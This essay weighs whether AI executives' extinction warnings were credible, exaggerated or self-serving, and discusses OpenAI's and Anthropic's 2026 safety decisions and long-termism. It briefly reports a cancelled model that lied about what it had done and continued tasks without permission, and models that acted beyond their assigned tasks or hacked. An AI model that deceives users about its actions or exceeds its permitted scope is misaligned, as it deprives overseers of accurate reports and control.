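The doubts raised in the article about OpenAI soon looked justified. In May 2024 Sutskever left the company, as did Jan Leike, with whom he had led the team working on control of superhuman AI. Leike said safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024), in Fortune, reported that OpenAI had not given the team the computing power it had promised. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. The non-profit kept formal control through the right to appoint the directors, but it had formal control in 2023 too. It also kept about 26 per cent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, and the old cap on investors' profits was removed.

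OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 is harder to fit with the article's pessimism. The company scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own safety tests. The model was more capable than its predecessors, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had become worse at being honest with users about what it had done and at seeking permission before continuing with tasks, as Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. No law or boardroom revolt forced the decision. Still, OpenAI gave up little. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, and by late November it had GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers also dislike software that deceives them and exceeds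 its instructions, so safety and commercial interest largely coincided in this case, whereas the board's job was to protect safety when the two conflicted.

Anthropic's restraint two months later was a harder test, because no failed product prompted it. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas,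 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees towards alignment work. But Anthropic's other research continued, and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure Lifland thought slightly too low.

The delay only partly answers the article's doubts. It shows that a company can give up time in a race, but Anthropic chose it freely, so nobody has learned whether the trust's directors could impose one on an unwilling chief executive. Outsiders also have trouble checking how much Anthropic gave up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the news on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have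 used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Amodei himself wanted a law that would let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, rather than asking the public to rely on voluntary restraint. Lifland saw "many huge problems" with such a power but supported it, because he thought it better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

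## Were the warnings credible, exaggerated or self-serving?

In 2023 Altman, who ran a company that sold AI, warned that AI might cause human extinction. Some people concluded that the danger must be real if even someone selling AI admitted it. Others concluded that he could not mean it, or that the warning was clever advertising. These judgements concern three separate questions that people often confused: whether AI threatens humanity, whether the people who warn of the threat believe in it, and whether their warnings help their companies.

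Whether the warnings were credible, whether they were exaggerated and whether they were self-serving are separate questions. A vaccine maker that warns of an epidemic will profit if people listen, but the epidemic may still come. Sincere people have predicted many disasters that never happened. Signing a warning is also uncertain evidence of belief, since Schneier signed the extinction statement without expecting extinction.

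### Would smarter machines obey?

In Waters and Thornhill's article, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the warnings most directly, calling it "preposterous" to believe that AI could threaten humanity. He had no doubt that machines would become smarter than people, but expected them to stay under human control, start a second Renaissance in learning, and help cure diseases and tackle climate change.

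LeCun shared Hinton's assumption that AI will surpass human intelligence but rejected his assumption that it will pursue control for itself. In the remarks that Waters and Thornhill quoted, LeCun predicted that AI would be obedient but gave no reason to expect this.

Even an AI that does what people ask might kill them. In a 2021 lecture, Stuart Russell imagined the United Nations asking a very capable AI to make the oceans less acidic. Knowing the danger of a badly specified goal, the UN insists that any by-products be non-toxic and harmless to fish. The AI designs a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and everyone slowly dies. Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, retold the story in a 2023 essay for the FT. Waters and Thornhill interviewed Russell but did not include this argument, so their article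 contains no direct reply to LeCun's claim about control.

Russell's story also has a weak point, because it assumes that people would let the machine release its catalyst without asking what else the reaction might do. LeCun could fairly say that engineers would check for side effects first.

Later events count modestly against LeCun's confidence. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both said that their models had acted on their own, beyond their assigned tasks, and Anthropic disclosed hacking by three of its models, as Veiga (2026) reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. Those incidents were nowhere near an existential catastrophe, but they make it hard to assume that obedience comes automatically with intelligence.

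### Long-termism and its critics

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described the people giving the warnings as a cult, no different from earlier millenarian movements, which expected an imminent upheaval of society. "They've whipped themselves into a frenzy," he wrote in June 2023.

If that were true, expert agreement would be weaker evidence of the risk, but it would not show that AI is safe. A hundred experts who adopted a belief from one another provide less evidence than a hundred who reached it separately. In *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), the blogger Zvi replied to the comparison with religion, arguing that it is lazy pattern-matching to dismiss plain reasoning about physical consequences because it sounds like religion or science fiction. He also answered the attack on motives with one of his own, calling Andreessen a "deliberate bad faith architect" of the backlash.

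Andreessen's side had in mind effective altruism, a movement that Toby Ord shaped with another Oxford philosopher, William MacAskill. Its adherents try to work out which uses of their money and careers do the most good. Long-termists argue that the interests of future people matter, and that there could be far more of them than there are people alive now. Extinction would prevent all of them from being born, so even a small reduction in its probability could be worth a great deal. If the future might hold 800 billion people, for example, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save eight billion expected lives, about as many as there are people alive today.

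Critics of long-termism told Waters and Thornhill that counting future people equally has sinister implications. Their interests would always outweigh those of people alive today because there will be so many of them, and a government could use this as an excuse to subjugate large parts of the population. Russell replied that it was "wrong-headed" to treat long-termism as "some weird, neo-fascist mentality". He said most adherents agree that the interests of future generations should be given less weight the further away they are.

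Discounting would blunt the objection. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, a person living 500 years from now counts for less than a hundredth of a person living today. But Russell's description does not fit some leading long-termists. Ord, for example, has argued against giving a life less weight just because it comes later. A long-termist who agrees with Ord needs a different answer to the critics, such as a rule against violating people's rights for the sake of a larger total good.

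The objection also doesn't apply to much of the case for worrying about AI, because someone can reject long-termism completely and still want to prevent extinction. Extinction would kill everyone alive today, so a 1 per cent chance of it is equivalent to about 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future people.

The likelihood of extinction matters more than how to weigh future generations. Long-termists told Waters and Thornhill that warning about AI was no different from warning about climate change, and that a risk can deserve attention even if nobody can measure it precisely. Ord said that, given all the variables, it was "a ridiculous argument" to claim that AI poses no existential risk "right now".

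They are right that a risk isn't negligible just because it is unmeasured. But the same reasoning would apply to any disaster somebody could imagine, so they still need evidence that this one is reasonably likely. Climate scientists can test their models against temperature records, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Ord's "right now" also goes further than some very worried researchers would. In September 2026, according to TheWrap, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent but thought the risk from existing models was low. He feared instead a superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves.

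Helen Toner's comparison of AI to alchemy applies to both camps. If AI developers cannot predict what their systems will do, neither LeCun's promise of control nor Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate has a theory behind it.

In the passage on whether the fears are justified, Waters and Thornhill give LeCun, Andreessen and the critics of long-termism about 220 words and the replies about 140, though the replies come last. But over the whole article, Russell, Ord and the investor Jaan Tallinn each speak several times, while LeCun and Andreessen appear once each.

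Where the Financial Times did not quote others, it mainly described the dispute. It called the people giving warnings "doomsayers" and long-termism "more downbeat" than Silicon Valley's usual outlook. It also reported that effective altruism's reputation had suffered that month, when a jury convicted one of its most prominent backers, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been a significant early investor in Anthropic. Ord answered that a single case cannot discredit a philosophy, any more than one politician can discredit liberalism. His reply is a fair defence of the ideas, but a weaker defence of the movement's judgement about whom to associate with.

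### Who gains from a warning?

The day after the extinction statement came out, the Independent article *The real reason companies are warning* (Griffin, 2023) called the warning "very convenient to the people making it". Critics have given several reasons why it might be.

One view is that fear works as advertising. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who predict the end of humanity are also telling investors how important their own work is, because a machine that could destroy everyone sounds worth a massive share of society's resources.

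But a sincere warning would also attract money. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, pointed out that people worried about AI safety believe both that AI will soon transform the world and that it might then cause extinction. The first belief, which the greatest optimists share, matters more to most investors. Yglesias recalled that most of the investment advice he had received from worried people was along the lines of "buy Nvidia". The money a warning attracts is therefore poor evidence that the person giving it is lying.

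Another charge is regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. Suppose a government required a $10 million safety review before the release of any new model. OpenAI, with $13 billion committed by Microsoft, could easily pay for it, but many start-ups could not, leaving OpenAI with fewer competitors. The suspicion was reasonable, because Altman had asked Congress for a licensing system shortly before he signed the extinction statement.

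Whether a proposal favours large firms depends on its details. The pause letter would have stopped only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which very few companies could build. It would have hurt OpenAI, the leading company, most and helped its rivals catch up. A cynic could suspect Musk of wanting that because of his quarrel with OpenAI, but that is a different motive from protecting the established leaders.

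The last charge is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* contrasts AI companies with the American tobacco industry, whose executives, facing evidence that smoking was dangerous, agreed in December 1953 to delay regulation by asking for more research. AI executives warn about AI themselves, but this could still serve their interests if the danger they choose to discuss is years away, while complaints about their present products call for action now. Malik (2023) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation*, an Observer column from the week after OpenAI reinstated Altman, that people should worry less about the technology than about who controls it.

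The charge of self-interest fits some of those who gave warnings much better than others. Hinton gave up his job at Google before speaking out, so he was not winning customers for an employer. Bengio, whose Montreal AI institute was academic rather than commercial, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Academics may benefit from attention and research grants, but they would not profit much from licensing that kept start-ups from competing with OpenAI.

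The sceptics had interests too. Andreessen invested in technology companies and opposed regulating them. LeCun worked for Meta, which competed with OpenAI and Google. If frightening the public were simply good marketing, Meta's leaders would have had reason to sign the extinction statement too, but none did. A reader who discounts Altman's fears because of his job should discount LeCun's reassurance for the same reason, and will then have to judge the arguments about the danger itself.

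### Other views in the FT in 2023

Hogarth's essay shows how poorly financial interest can predict a person's position. He invested in AI companies in Europe and the US for a living, but he asked them to slow the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. He called AGI "God-like AI" and feared it could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. He wanted companies to cooperate, spend more on alignment and accept some government oversight, according to Longreads. He also wrote that AI was already harming particular groups of people, so his worry about extinction did not lead him to ignore present harms.

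Aidan Gomez, who ran Cohere, a start-up that sold AI models to businesses, thought the two concerns did compete for attention. He told the FT in June that debating extinction all the time was "an absurd use of our time" (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use’*). He considered a takeover by AGI extremely unlikely and the six-month pause impossible to carry out.

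Gomez was most worried about social media. He feared that automated accounts nobody could distinguish from people might repeat an idea until it looked like a consensus, and that people would adopt it because "we're herd animals". He wanted platforms to verify that users were human. He also thought it reckless to let a chatbot give medical advice without a doctor's oversight. These are serious problems with clearer remedies than anyone has for extinction, but that isn't evidence about how likely extinction is. Gomez also had a business that a pause might have harmed.

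Robert Shrimsley, an FT columnist, satirised the companies' apparent contradiction in *Don’t blame us for AI’s threat to humanity, we’re just the technologists*. He suggested that people who thought their invention might wipe out humanity could try not inventing it. Amateur inventors in English potting sheds, he wrote, usually work out for themselves that a machine likely to burn the house down is a bad idea. In his closing scene, the makers protest "We signed a statement" when the machines ask why they carried on despite knowing the risks.

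Shrimsley anticipated the companies' main excuse, that Google could not let Microsoft win. Max Tegmark, who organised the pause letter, took it more seriously. He told The Guardian (2023) that executives were carrying on because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) describes the same problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies may both prefer that both slow down. But each has a reason to continue whatever the other does, because continuing lets it pull ahead if the other slows down and keeps it from falling behind if the other continues.

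This explains how someone could sincerely fear AI and keep building it. The explanation weakens as the feared outcome gets worse, because nobody wins a race that ends in extinction. An executive who expects extinction has to argue instead that a careful company should build the technology first, which may be true but is also convenient for someone who wants to continue.

A comment piece in the Financial Times in spring 2023 called for independent institutions with the power to audit AI companies' algorithms and restrict their use. Auditors with access to a company's systems would have less need to guess at its chief executive's beliefs and motives.

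### The dispute over motives in autumn 2026

The argument resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" (City AM, *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*). Within days, Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed that development should slow, according to Isaac's *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026).

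*AI安全警示再升级* (2026), an article on the Chinese business website 虎嗅网, reports that Coxon left two months before he would have received a large grant of shares. Like Hinton's resignation, his departure at that point is good evidence that he meant what he said. Hubinger's support for Coxon is also hard to read as salesmanship, because Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe.

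The science writer Philip Ball was unimpressed by such credentials. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argued that people who work in AI have mostly made wrong predictions and that their jobs make them less reliable commentators. In October he went further in Prospect magazine, arguing in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had imposed the extinction story on everyone else by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else could understand. He thought journalists had asked far too little about where the claims came from.

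Ball is right that knowing how to train a model does not qualify anyone to forecast the fate of civilisation. But his own history of the idea that AI poses an existential risk makes it hard to blame the industry for it. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's repeated warnings, and neither man was selling AI. Companies may have found the idea useful and spread it, but outsiders had been raising it long before ChatGPT.

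The warnings did not clearly make the companies richer. 虎嗅网 reported that shares in AI-related companies fell by as much as 13 per cent after the executives called for a slowdown. Yet Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing at a target value of $2 trillion, and some investors thought stricter rules would protect the leading firms and raise their value. Folha de S.Paulo's *Os dez dias que fizeram soar o alerta sobre IA* (2026), a Reuters report in Portuguese, found that investors were keeping billions invested in AI despite the crisis of confidence.

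*Alguns no Vale do Silício estão questionando apelos por uma desaceleração* (Huang and Isaac, 2026) reported that other technology leaders saw sensational talk of risk as a way to hinder competition. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's talk of a pause was genuine and that Amodei wanted to go "full speed ahead". Anthropic's six-week training delay in November is some evidence against his view, though a company could also make a small concession just to look sincere.

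Writers on the American left disagreed about the warnings. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) accused the executives of drawing attention away from data centres and AI weapons while they got rich. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published the same day, Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Both writers distrusted the companies, but only Futrelle took that as a reason to act on their warning.

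Martin Wolf, the FT's chief economics commentator, had reached a similar conclusion with an argument that didn't depend on whether anyone was sincere. In his June column, *We have to manage the AI revolution*, he wrote that civilisation might not survive the shocks that AI threatens, and that "uncertainty justifies readiness, not complacency". This is close to the long-termists' reply of 2023, but Wolf was also thinking of people alive now, and he insisted that humans remain accountable for machines' decisions in war and biological research. In *Mundo precisa regulamentar IA*, he suggested something like a disarmament treaty between the US and China. In September, The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) also supported slowing innovation, while admitting that this would be hard practically and politically.

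Thornhill, Waters's co-author in 2023, wrote in his own Straits Times article, *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), that it is "probably worth paying attention" when companies admit to releasing powerful models that they neither fully understand nor control. He gave the admission more weight because a succession of former employees had said the companies could not be trusted.

Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, published a middle position. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) wanted governments to take Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with China. That makes the design of the rules more important than the motives of the people asking for them. According to 虎嗅网, the companies were already divided over the design. Amodei wanted the government to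 be able to block unsafe models, Hassabis favoured an industry body like the one that polices American stockbrokers, and Altman preferred to let the laboratories start on their own. Altman's option would leave the most power with the companies, so a government worried about regulatory capture has most reason to refuse it.
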